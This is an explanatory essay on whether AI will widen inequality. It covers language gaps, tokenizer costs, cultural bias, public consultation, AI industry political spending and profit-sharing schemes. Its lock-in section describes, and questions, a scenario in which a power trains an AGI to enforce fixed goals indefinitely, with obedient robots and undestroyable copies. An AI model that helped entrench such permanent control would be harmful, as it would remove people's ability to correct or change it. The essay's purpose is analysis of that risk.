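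Most languages don't appear in these tests. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and the UN panel cites an estimate that over 1,000 of them have enough speakers, digital use and data for developers to include them properly. Those languages are left out mainly because nobody has paid for the work. The panel also reports that models give unsafe answers more often in languages with little training data than in English, and that safeguards may miss local dangers. For instance, a filter that catches American bank fraud might not recognise a mobile-money scam in Swahili.

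Speakers of some languages also pay more for the same answer. Developers charge by the token, and their software usually breaks English into fewer tokens than other languages. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov et al., 2023) found that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. A clinic working in a language that needs more tokens pays up to 15 times as much, waits longer for each answer, and can fit less of a patient's history into a single request.

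OpenAI has shown that developers can fix most of this. Its *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) compared how many tokens the same short greeting used under the company's old and new systems. The count fell from 145 to 33 in Gujarati, an Indian language, and from 27 to 24 in English, so the Gujarati greeting went from costing 5.4 times as much as the English one to 1.4 times as much. OpenAI chose the example and the languages, so the improvement elsewhere may be smaller. Subscribers who pay a flat fee may not notice the difference, but it affects the price of every local app built on the model.

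### Whose values the answers resemble

Researchers usually study a model's values by asking it questions from international opinion surveys and comparing its answers with people's. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared five OpenAI models with survey data from 107 countries and territories. All five models gave answers closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

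When the researchers told the newer models to answer like a person from a particular country, the answers moved closer to that country's for 71–81% of countries and territories. So users can often get a more familiar perspective by asking for it. But most people won't think to ask, and the instruction didn't help for the other 19–29% of places.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a larger study from 2025, found that models also offer too narrow a range of views. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the responses of 21 leading models. People differed from each other much more than the models did. If both of the answers a rater sees during training express similar values, developers can't tell from the rater's choice whether they would have preferred a third. Hiring more raters in Lagos would not help much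 unless developers also gave them more varied answers to choose from.

Researchers disagree about how much weight to put on survey tests. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that a model's apparent cultural values could change with small differences in how they asked the questions, and that its values on one topic did not reliably predict its values on another. Precise rankings of which country a model most resembles therefore don't mean much. The finding that models are more alike than people are is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on any one model having a stable national outlook.

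It is also unclear whether a model should agree with most people in its user's country. In a country where most people think wives should obey their husbands, a woman asking about divorce may be much better off with a model that doesn't share that view. A chatbot that matched national averages would favor majorities over minorities in every country. People can reasonably want a model to understand their society without repeating its most common opinions, and a survey test can't distinguish a model that fails to understand those opinions from one that understands and disagrees. Developers currently decide which disagreements are acceptable, which is a political choice.

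### Asking the public about the rules

The best-documented attempt to share that choice is *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), a project by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. Around 1,000 American adults proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. The researchers turned the popular rules into a constitution and trained a model on it. This constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. The model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's rules and showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, such as age and disability.

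This was good evidence that public rules are workable. However, the model was an experiment that Anthropic never sold. The company later added one principle from the exercise, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. So the participants did change a real product, but only where Anthropic let them, and all of them lived in the United States.

Other companies have consulted people in more countries. In 2023 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic methods, and in *Collective alignment* (2025) it compared its Model Spec with the views of more than 1,000 people around the world. It found broad agreement. Where people disagreed with the Spec, OpenAI changed some passages and left others unchanged.

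A sample of 1,000 people can estimate a population's opinion to within about three percentage points. If the sample is spread evenly over 20 countries, each country has only 50 respondents and a margin of error of about 14 points. These consultations can show what people think on average, but they can barely detect differences between what Kenyans and Indonesians want.

The bigger weakness is that the companies chose the questions, interpreted the answers and decided what to adopt. As far as the published accounts show, none promised in advance to accept a result it disliked. Participants could not check whether a new model followed the rules they had proposed, or object if a later version dropped them.

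Companies have some good reasons to keep the final say. They are legally responsible for what their products do, a majority might vote for rules that hurt a minority, and most people don't have time to study the risks of a model that can find software flaws. But a company could keep a veto and still bind itself more than any of these firms did, for instance by promising to publish its reasons whenever it rejects a popular proposal. Meta already goes further with its Oversight Board, whose rulings on individual posts are binding, although its broader recommendations are not.

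A university in Accra can download an open-weight model and retrain it on local languages and rules without asking permission. For people with the skills and computing power, this gives more control than any consultation has. The UN panel notes that sensitive data can then stay in the country, but warns that retraining can weaken safeguards against misuse.

### Governments with little say

Heavy use doesn't give a country much control either. In early 2026, 70% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI, compared with 31% in the United States. But in 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models and Chinese institutions produced 35, while the rest of the world, including the Emirates, produced 13.

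The UN panel, like the World Bank, warns about depending on foreign models and cloud services. It also cites the UN trade and development agency's count of 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Many rich countries are not much better prepared, since most of their governments lack staff who understand the technology well enough to regulate it.

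The panel is a modest improvement. Its members include researchers from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Ethiopia, Senegal and Uganda, so people from poorer countries now help to decide what counts as evidence. Its mandate does not include recommending policies. According to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" were largely setting the speed and direction of AI.

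The panel suggests that countries might have to pool their money, data, computing power and talent to build AI of their own. Buying together could also help. A ministry that buys chatbots for 200,000 pupils can't demand much from OpenAI or Google, but 20 ministries buying for 50 million pupils could require good Hausa and Amharic in the contract, and pay only if independent tests confirmed it.

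## What could make the gap last

A gap in wealth or influence lasts only if something keeps favouring those ahead. Without that, a ministry that gets a poor deal on chatbots this year can demand a better one next year. The five main candidates are wealth that compounds, ownership that outsiders cannot buy into, users who find it too hard to leave, political influence, and AI systems that carry out an owner's aims indefinitely. The first four are much older than AI, so we know something about how they fail.

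### Wealth that compounds

Suppose the average member of one group has ten times as much wealth as the average member of another. If the richer group's wealth grows by 7% a year and the other's by 3%, the ratio after t years is:

ratio = 10 × (1.07 / 1.03)^t

After 50 years, it is about 67 to 1. If both groups' wealth grows at the same rate, the ratio stays at 10 to 1, whether that rate is 3% or 7%. So high returns alone don't widen the gap. The richer group must also earn more on each dollar than the other group does, or save more of what it earns, and keep doing so for decades. Several ordinary things can prevent that:

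| Change to the example | Ratio after 50 years |
|---|---|
| None | 67 to 1 |
| The richer group spends more, so its wealth grows by only 3% a year | 10 to 1 |
| The richer group's numbers double every 25 years, while the other group's stay the same | 17 to 1 |
| The richer group pays a 40% inheritance tax after 25 years and again after 50 | 24 to 1 |
| The richer group's growth rate falls by 0.1 percentage points a year until it reaches 3% | 22 to 1 |

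The richer group would have to spend about 4% of its wealth each year to bring its growth down to 3%. That is easy for someone with $1 million and hard for someone with $100 billion, so spending restrains the largest fortunes least. Heirs who marry each other recombine their inheritances, so dividing wealth among heirs narrows the gap only if rich families marry outside their group or have more children than others.

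The effect of a tax depends heavily on who receives the revenue. The table assumes that the revenue adds to neither group's wealth. If the two groups were the same size and the government gave the first round of tax to the poorer one, the ratio would drop from 26 to 1.4 at once. Falling returns do much less, because they only stop the gap from widening. Narrowing it from 67 to 1 back to 10 to 1 would take another 50 years with the growth rates reversed.

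Over centuries, these brakes seem to have worked on most family fortunes. The economists Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti compared surnames in Florentine tax records from 1427 and 2011, and found that families who were rich in 1427 still tended to earn more nearly six centuries later, but the effect was small. People with the surname of a family near the top in 1427 earned about 5% more than those with the surname of a family near the bottom.

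Gaps between countries have been more persistent. South Korea's income per person rose from roughly a tenth of the American level in 1960 to well over half today. But by the World Bank's count, only 13 of the 101 economies that were middle-income in 1960 had become high-income by 2008. South Korea also caught up largely by exporting what its low-paid workers made, which would be much harder if factories no longer needed workers.

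### A lead that speeds itself up

A firm that uses its AI models to develop better ones might get a growth advantage that ordinary wealth does not provide. Suppose two developers make the same progress, but one starts six months later, and each developer's capability first doubles in six months. If every doubling takes six months, the leader always has twice the follower's capability. If each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, then two years after the leader started, it has nearly nine times the follower's capability. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) that such progress could soon turn a small lead into a decisive advantage for one country or alliance.

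However, the follower in this example is never more than six months behind. It would close the gap quickly if progress slowed, or if it could steal or imitate the leader's methods. 80,000 Hours accepts that the feedback might fade, or that AI progress might come to depend less on expensive training and more on running models for longer, which could let more firms reach the frontier. A leader would therefore have to turn its temporary advantage into something more durable, such as property, favourable laws or military power.

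### Ownership that outsiders cannot buy into

The growth of the leading AI firms would do much less to entrench inequality if anyone could buy shares on the same terms as the founders, but most people cannot buy shares in a private company. US securities rules reserve most such investments for people who are already well off, to protect everyone else from losing their savings. A company that grows from $1 billion to $1 trillion before it lists on a stock exchange can multiply its early investors' money by almost 1,000. If its value then triples, people who buy at the listing triple their money.

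Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) noted in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth close to $1 trillion and were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic went public in November. AI developers need so much money for chips and data centres that they can hardly avoid selling shares, which makes it difficult to exclude outside investors from the industry. That could change if the leading firms became profitable enough to fund their own growth.

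Listing a company on the stock market spreads its profits more widely than it spreads control. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of Meta but has most of the votes, because he holds shares that carry ten votes each. A teacher whose pension fund owns Meta shares gets richer when Meta does, but has no real say in whom the company serves. A family in Malawi with no savings gets neither profits nor votes unless a government or charity buys shares for it.

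Closed ownership also matters less if the closed firm loses its lead. An investor with a small stake in every large technology company is little affected by which one wins. Competition can therefore destroy one founder's fortune without narrowing the gap between owners of capital and everyone else.

### Users who find it too costly to leave

A platform can keep customers for years after a better one appears if switching would mean losing their contacts, their files or an assistant adapted to their habits. The prospect of these losses deters existing users much more than new ones. Suppose a platform has 90% of all users and none of them ever switches. Each year, 2% of the population dies and is replaced by the same number of young adults, who split evenly between the platform and two equally good rivals. The platform's share falls to 68% after 25 years and 54% after 50.

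A platform can stay dominant across generations only if newcomers also have a reason to join it, as they do with social networks. Chatbots mostly lack that advantage, which helps explain why ChatGPT lost about a quarter of its share of website visits in a year. If AI agents made switching easy, staying dominant would be even harder.

Technology leaders have also lost their positions when a new kind of device led buyers to choose a supplier again. IBM dominated large computers but lost control of the personal computer to Microsoft and Intel, which supplied its software and chips. Nokia sold about 40% of the world's mobile phones in late 2007 but agreed to sell its phone business six years later. However, a rich firm that misses one change can often use its money to enter the next market. Microsoft largely missed the smartphone, yet it became one of the three largest cloud companies and an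 early investor in OpenAI.

These changes are good evidence that today's AI leaders will not still lead in 2076, but weaker evidence that ordinary people will gain influence. When Nokia's customers bought iPhones, they got a better phone, but Apple set the rules for it. The centre of the phone industry moved from Finland to California, but that did not give people in poor countries more ownership of the industry.

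### Political influence

Companies with enough political influence could protect their other advantages, for instance by keeping taxes on capital low or persuading regulators to allow a merger. Clarke and Whittlestone point out that lobbying to preserve existing subsidies and tax loopholes also makes policy slow and difficult to change. They add that technology companies can pay much higher salaries than governments, so regulators may understand the technology less well than the companies they regulate.

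Carvalho argues that governments desperate for growth and afraid of foreign rivals might give AI companies their own, more lenient laws. The companies could then buy up firms in other industries, such as energy and logistics, and eventually put pressure on a country by cutting off its access to AI. Carvalho says this part of the argument depends on how easily and cheaply other developers can catch up with the best models.

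Firms can entrench themselves this way only if they want roughly the same laws and politicians fear them more than they fear voters. Neither condition held in the American midterm elections of November 2026, which were a good test of both.

AI companies and their leaders gave more than $180 million to political groups before the elections, according to Campaign Legal Center, which advocates stricter limits on such donations. Much of the money went to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The industry could afford to spend far more, since Meta alone takes in $180 million in revenue about every six hours.

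The two main networks disagree about regulation. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, favours light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. OpenAI president Greg Brockman is also among its biggest donors. Public First, which has significant support from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

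The networks spent over $20 million fighting each other over one candidate in a Democratic primary for Congress, Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law. That was about two-fifths of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Leading the Future helped to defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

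The industry did badly in November as well. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the next morning. Those figures include a lot of cryptocurrency money, so they don't isolate the effect of AI donors. But Stan reported that even OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

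The networks had aims besides winning close races. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, and Leading the Future was spending mostly on safe seats. A donation to a candidate who is certain to win can't change the result, but it may make the new member of Congress more willing to take the donor's calls. We will know more about the effect of this spending when Congress votes on AI bills.

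Lobbying also continues whoever wins elections. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier (POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026)). Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026)). At least 99 bills related to AI were before Congress, and few voters will follow the details of more than one or two. Lobbying therefore seems a better route to lasting influence than elections, though POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight.

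### Public opposition

In the midterms, voters restricted or banned data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Some of its towns banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and others banned all data centres. In a Gallup poll in May, seven in ten Americans opposed having an AI data centre in their own community.

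It is harder to say how much this opposition affected who won seats in Congress. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the day after the election had records favourable to the AI industry. But Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026), and Republican members were already much more supportive of data centres. To know whether those records reduced Republicans' votes, we would have to compare the members who lost with similar Republicans who kept their seats.

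The opposition was also mostly about electricity, water, noise and land. A town that bans a data centre may just send it to another state or country, and the ban doesn't give anyone a share of the profits. It could also help firms that have already built data centres, by making computing power scarcer. Still, the results show that voters can beat a rich industry when they can see what it is doing and dislike it, though a tax exemption or a list of trusted partners is much harder to see than a data centre.

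AI could make these things even harder to notice. In a fictional story by 80,000 Hours, two AI companies want to merge, and most people ask their personal AI advisers what to think. The advisers run on the two companies' models and argue persuasively for the merger. This would work in practice only if people lacked independent sources of advice, which is one reason to want several AI companies and open-weight models.

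The political influence of the rich has failed on a much larger scale before. Carvalho notes that the Industrial Revolution led to political upheaval and the threat of socialist revolution, which the advanced economies built welfare states to prevent. Factory owners were rich and well connected, but their governments feared the millions of workers. That precedent is less reassuring if governments stop depending on workers.

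### AI that carries out its owner's aims indefinitely

Until now, no ruler or founder has been able to control what happens long after their death, because their successors want different things and the institutions they leave behind change or collapse. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, could remove these limits.

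On one definition, a feature of society becomes locked in when its long-run future is really uncertain beforehand and far less uncertain afterwards. The feature doesn't have to stay exactly the same. For example, which of two countries came to dominate the world might settle a great deal about the next thousand years, even if the dominant country's government kept changing.

MacAskill summarises their argument by imagining a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution forever:

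1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means of enforcement, for instance by building police and military robots that obey the constitution and defer to the AGI in disputes.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. It regularly reloads the original to check that later versions, which learn and change as they work, still have the same goals.

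The fourth step is the important difference from human institutions. American judges who disagree about what James Madison and Alexander Hamilton meant by the Constitution can't bring either man back to ask him.

One country could do this within its own borders, and two countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty if each could verify what the other's AI systems were trained to do. MacAskill adds that today's powerful people could also keep control by, for example, living indefinitely or choosing the values of the AI systems that succeed them. If people later settle other star systems and can easily defend them, whoever claims or buys those systems first might keep them for good.

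A more ordinary version fits the platform scenario better. Suppose a founder leaves a controlling share of a company to a trust managed by an AI, with instructions to reinvest the profits and never give up control. The trust would have no heirs to divide the fortune and would not spend it on luxuries, so two of the four brakes in the compounding example would disappear, leaving only taxes and falling returns.

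Medieval monasteries, for example, had no heirs to divide their land, so they held it for centuries while donors kept giving them more. English kings restricted such gifts from 1279, partly because they could not collect inheritance dues on land the monasteries held. In the 1530s, Henry VIII took the monasteries' land. An AI trust would also be vulnerable to a government that changed the law, unless the trust's owner controlled that government.

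### Does temporary power become permanent?

MacAskill thinks lock-in could begin before anyone can make it permanent. Leaders who can keep power for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether leaders can hold power indefinitely depends on how quickly their risk of losing it falls. If they have a 90% chance of keeping power at each stage, they have about a 35% chance of keeping it through ten stages, or roughly 10,000 years, and they almost certainly lose it eventually. But if the risk starts at 10% and halves at every stage, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power. Past rulers had no reliable way to keep lowering this risk, because each succession created new dangers, but AI might provide one.

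The usual objection is that the effects of what we do now will "wash out" over time, because history has been in constant flux. MacAskill replies that the flux could end, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest. For example, new technology has been one of the main causes of upheaval, and it would stop being one if people had invented nearly everything possible. This reply is reasonable, but a limit to technology could also help those who are behind, since they could catch up once the leaders had nothing left to discover. To stay ahead, the leaders would then need to own or control something that the others could not copy.

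Some people who take lock-in seriously think the case for it is incomplete. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but he called lock-in one of the weakest points of that argument in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, and described an earlier discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". That discussion relied partly on informal notes by Riedel, who later developed the idea with Finnveden and Shulman.

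Competition is another problem for anyone who wants to make a set of aims permanent. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that human values came from harsh competition for survival, and that values tend to drift when competition relaxes. If Millidge is right, a company with rivals may have to give up any aim that costs it money, while one without rivals may gradually lose track of its aims. Finnveden and colleagues would counter drift by repeatedly checking against the stored original. That could work for an AI system's goals, but the original would not settle questions about inventions and disputes that its makers never imagined.

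Rigid institutions may also be easier to break. Carvalho's paper opens with Edmund Burke's warning that a state with no means of changing has no means of preserving itself. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may have given some of their liberal values extremely long-lasting influence, since those values are still recognisable after more than 250 years. But the Constitution has survived partly because Americans amended it, including to abolish slavery. An AI that enforced the founders' original intentions might have prevented abolition or caused a second civil war. MacAskill allows for this by including values that have their own rules for change, but an AI's owner who wanted to stay in charge might leave those rules out.

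For now, the main obstacle is technical. If owners can't rely on an AI system to follow instructions for a week, they can't trust it to manage a fortune for a thousand years. MacAskill expects this to change, and in August 2025 cited forecasts of a 77% chance that AGI would arrive by 2045. Even so, MacAskill does not treat permanent lock-in as certain, and estimates that events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty over how good the long-run future will be.

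## Whether the gains can be shared across borders

A government can reduce inequality among its own citizens by taxing the winners, but it rarely sends much of the money abroad. The mostly rich members of the OECD spend about a fifth of their output on social programmes such as pensions and health care. In 2024 the main donor countries gave about 0.3% of their national income in foreign aid. AI profits arise mainly in the United States, while most of the people AI might leave behind live elsewhere and can't vote in US elections.

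Development aid is also shrinking. *Bill Gates pushes for 'smart use' of AI* (Pollard, 2026) reports that 26 of the 34 wealthiest nations cut theirs in 2025. Any plan to share AI's gains must either work without aid money or persuade governments that are giving less to fund it.

### How far a levy would go

Suppose AI companies made $500 billion a year in profit. (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together earned slightly less than that in 2024, though much of it had little to do with AI.) A 1% levy would raise $5 billion, and a 20% levy $100 billion. What each person received would depend on who shared the money:

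| Recipients | 1% levy, per person each year | 20% levy, per person each year |
|---|---|---|
| 800 million people in extreme poverty | $6.25 | $125 |
| 340 million Americans | $15 | $294 |
| Everyone in the world | $0.61 | $12 |

For someone living on $3 a day, $125 is about 11% of a year's income and $6.25 is 0.6%. The smaller sum could still do a lot of good if it bought the right thing, since Rori, the mathematics tutor in Ghana, cost about $5 per student. But members of Congress who sent the larger levy abroad would be turning down nearly $300 for each of their constituents.

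One argument for sharing AI profits across borders is that people in other countries helped to generate them. *Democratising AI* (2023) points out that generative AI draws its value from training data that people produced over centuries, and treats sharing the profits partly as payment for that work. This argument gives a novelist in Lagos some claim on OpenAI's profits, but it doesn't provide a way to collect them.

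### The Windfall Clause

A company might find it easier to give away a fortune it doesn't have yet. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. The share would rise with the company's profits as a percentage of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year:

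| Part of the company's profits | Share it must donate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of gross world product | 0% |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in a year when the world produces $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.4 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.3 trillion. The total is $488 billion, slightly less than 10% of its profit.

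The promise is cheap because the company will probably never have to pay. If it has a 1% chance of reaching such profits by 2060, and would then owe the same amount every year, the expected cost in today's terms is about $650 million. By comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave about $414 million in cash. O'Keefe and colleagues think the low expected cost would also lead American courts to allow the promise, since courts judge a company's decisions by what its managers could expect at the time. Facebook, for example, gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million, and the options later brought in more than $5 billion.

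Money committed through a private contract can also go anywhere in the world, which O'Keefe and colleagues consider a main advantage over most taxes. They accept that taxation might be better overall, but convincing a few companies seems easier to them than winning over political majorities. They leave open who would distribute the money.

The clause would raise little from several rich platforms that split the profits. The world now produces about $120 trillion a year, so a company would owe nothing until its annual profits passed $120 billion, and the 20% rate would start at $1.2 trillion. One company earning all of the $500 billion in the levy example would owe $3.8 billion, but five companies earning $100 billion each would owe nothing.

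Enforcement is the other weakness, because a company that owed hundreds of billions of dollars would have a reason to avoid paying and the lawyers to help it try. It might, for example, pay dividends to shareholders to avoid triggering the clause. *England & Wales & Windfalls* suggests reducing this risk with explicit duties to act in good faith. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, by a law student, adds that English courts might treat terms meant to secure adequate damages as a penalty and strike them out. No leading AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause.

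### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. From 2019 it capped its investors' returns, with the first investors limited to 100 times their investment. Anything beyond the caps belonged to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and kept control of it.

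The change made the non-profit richer in most futures and poorer in the ones the Windfall Clause was designed for. Suppose, to simplify, that all the caps had added up to $1 trillion:

| Total that OpenAI pays its owners | Non-profit's share with the caps | Non-profit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

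The caps would have paid more once the total passed about $1.35 trillion. But they depended on OpenAI choosing to keep them, and the company dropped them before they had paid anything.

At the end of 2025 the OpenAI Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion, more than those of any other American charity, according to a tax filing obtained by The New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.025% of its assets. American law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% a year, which would have been more than $8 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation doesn't count as private. It had only just received its shares, though, and had started the year with $14 million.

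The OpenAI Foundation's giving rose sharply in 2026. In March its chair, Taylor, said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. By December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars of that, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元* (2026). Its best-known promise, $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting society from AI's risks, has no published deadline.

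Little of the early money left the United States. The OpenAI Foundation's first large round of grants, $40.5 million, went to 208 American community organisations (*Update on the People-First AI Fund*). It has since committed $60 million, or 60 cents per farmer, to bring weather and crop-disease forecasts to 100 million small farmers in East Africa and South and Southeast Asia over three years (*AI forecasting for smallholder farmers*). The money may be well spent, because a forecast costs almost nothing to copy and randomised trials suggest that farmers make better decisions when they get one in time.

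The foundation's wealth also depends on the business it is supposed to control. Taylor (2025), who chaired the boards of both the foundation and the company, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the foundation's stake will be worth more "the more OpenAI succeeds as a company." If OpenAI earns most by serving its top users, the foundation has a financial reason to let it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated changes to the 2025 restructuring on behalf of people in those states, but nobody did so for people in Bangladesh.

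### Public wealth funds

Governments can also own part of the AI industry and pay the returns to their citizens. Alaska has paid its residents dividends from its oil fund since 1982, between $1,000 and $2,000 each in most recent years. Norway's much larger fund invests oil money abroad and owns about 1.5% of the shares in the world's listed companies, including the big American technology firms.

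*OpenAI Offers US Government a 5% Equity Stake* (Torres, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Sam Altman was discussing a 5% stake in OpenAI for an American public fund. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to own far more. With OpenAI worth close to $1 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth about $50 billion. If the fund paid out 4% of that each year, each American would get about $6. People in other countries would get nothing, and the American government would have a new reason to protect OpenAI's profits from foreign taxes and regulators.

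Other countries could buy shares themselves, now that more AI companies are listed. This would work as insurance for a country whose exports AI threatens. Suppose a country fears losing $500 million a year in call-centre work. To replace that income with a 4% annual payout, it would need a fund of $12.5 billion. If AI shares rose fivefold as the work disappeared, it could build that fund by investing $2.5 billion beforehand.

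But $2.5 billion is a lot for a country that needs electricity and schools, and the shares might lose value. Borrowing to buy them would be even riskier. Public wealth funds mostly help countries that already have savings, so they preserve wealth well but do little to spread it unless a donor pays for the shares.

A fund that paid 800 million people $125 each a year, at the same 4%, would need $2.5 trillion, or 15 times what the OpenAI Foundation held at the end of 2025. But the recipients would own the fund, whereas a foreign government can cancel an aid programme in one budget.

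### Taxing platforms where their customers are

A country normally taxes a foreign company's profits only if the company has a presence there, such as an office or a factory. A platform can earn a great deal from a country's users without one. Digital services taxes apply instead to the revenue that large platforms earn from local users. More than a dozen countries have such a tax (Xinhua, *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax*, 2026). Britain's rate is 2% (Ingham, *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants*, 2026), and the tax raised about £800 million in the 2024–25 financial year.

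These taxes are crude. A 2% tax on revenue takes 5% of profits from a company with a 40% profit margin and 20% from one with a 10% margin. A company that is losing money still has to pay. Platforms can also pass the cost on, as Google did when it added 2% to British advertisers' bills. Governments mostly designed these taxes for search engines, social networks and online marketplaces, so they may not cover chatbot subscriptions.

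The American government objects that nearly all the companies that pay digital services taxes are American. On 26 June 2026, President Donald Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed such a tax, and said the tariff would override existing trade deals. The European Union had ratified its own trade deal with the United States a day earlier, and it refused to back down, according to *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (Stan, 2026).

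Legal limits would make the threat harder to carry out. In February the Supreme Court had struck down the tariffs Trump imposed under emergency powers, and the law behind their replacement allows tariffs for only 150 days. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 is a more durable route, which lets the government retaliate against unfair trade practices after an investigation. The government used it in November against 14 economies, but over manufacturing capacity, not digital taxes (USTR (2026), the US trade representative's office).

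Threats alone were enough to make Canada drop its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A poor country would be in a much weaker position. If platforms earn $100 million a year from its advertisers, a 3% tax raises $3 million. If the country also sells $1 billion of clothing to the United States and a tariff halves those sales, it loses $500 million in exports.

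The OECD tried to replace these taxes with an agreement that more than 130 countries backed in 2021. Its plan applied to companies with more than €20 billion in revenue and a profit margin above 10%. Countries where the customers lived could tax a quarter of the profits above that margin. If a company made a $40 billion profit on $100 billion of revenue, for example, the first $10 billion would be exempt, and other countries could tax $7.5 billion of the remaining $30 billion. A country with 1% of the company's sales could tax $75 million of that, and would collect about $19 million at a 25% rate.

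The plan needed a treaty that, under its terms, could hardly take effect without the United States, where many of the companies have their headquarters. The OECD published a text in 2023, but Congress never ratified it, and in January 2025 Trump declared that the OECD's tax deal had no force in the United States. UN members are negotiating a separate tax convention, but the United States walked out of those talks in February 2025.

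The OECD's plan would do little for the poorest countries even if it took effect, because it divides profits according to sales. A country with 0.01% of the sales in the example would collect less than $200,000. Digital services taxes have the same weakness. Both can move money from California to France, but they reach few of the people who are too poor to interest advertisers.

### Making platforms open up

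Competition rules can spread gains without a tax. Suppose app developers in Kenya sell $100 million a year through a platform that keeps 30%. A 3% tax on the platform's $30 million would give Kenya's government $900,000. A rule that cut the platform's fee to 15% would leave the developers with $15 million more.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act is the best-known law of this kind. It applies to companies the European Commission names as "gatekeepers" because many businesses must go through them to reach customers. Gatekeepers must let users move their data elsewhere, must not favour their own products in rankings, and in some cases must make their services work with competitors' services. The Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue.

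The results so far are small. WhatsApp's European users can now exchange messages with people on two much smaller services, and iPhone owners in the EU can install apps from stores that Apple doesn't run. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million. The law's first list of 22 gatekeeper services included no chatbot, although its rules on phones and search engines can affect which AI assistants people use.

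The benefits mostly stay in Europe. EU law forced Apple to open the iPhone to other app stores there, but Apple kept it closed in Kenya. Other governments can copy the law, as Japan partly has, but a platform loses less by leaving a small market. After Nigeria fined Meta $220 million, Meta warned in 2025 that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram there. The services stayed, but Nigeria has more than 200 million people, and a smaller country such as Malawi could not count on the same result.

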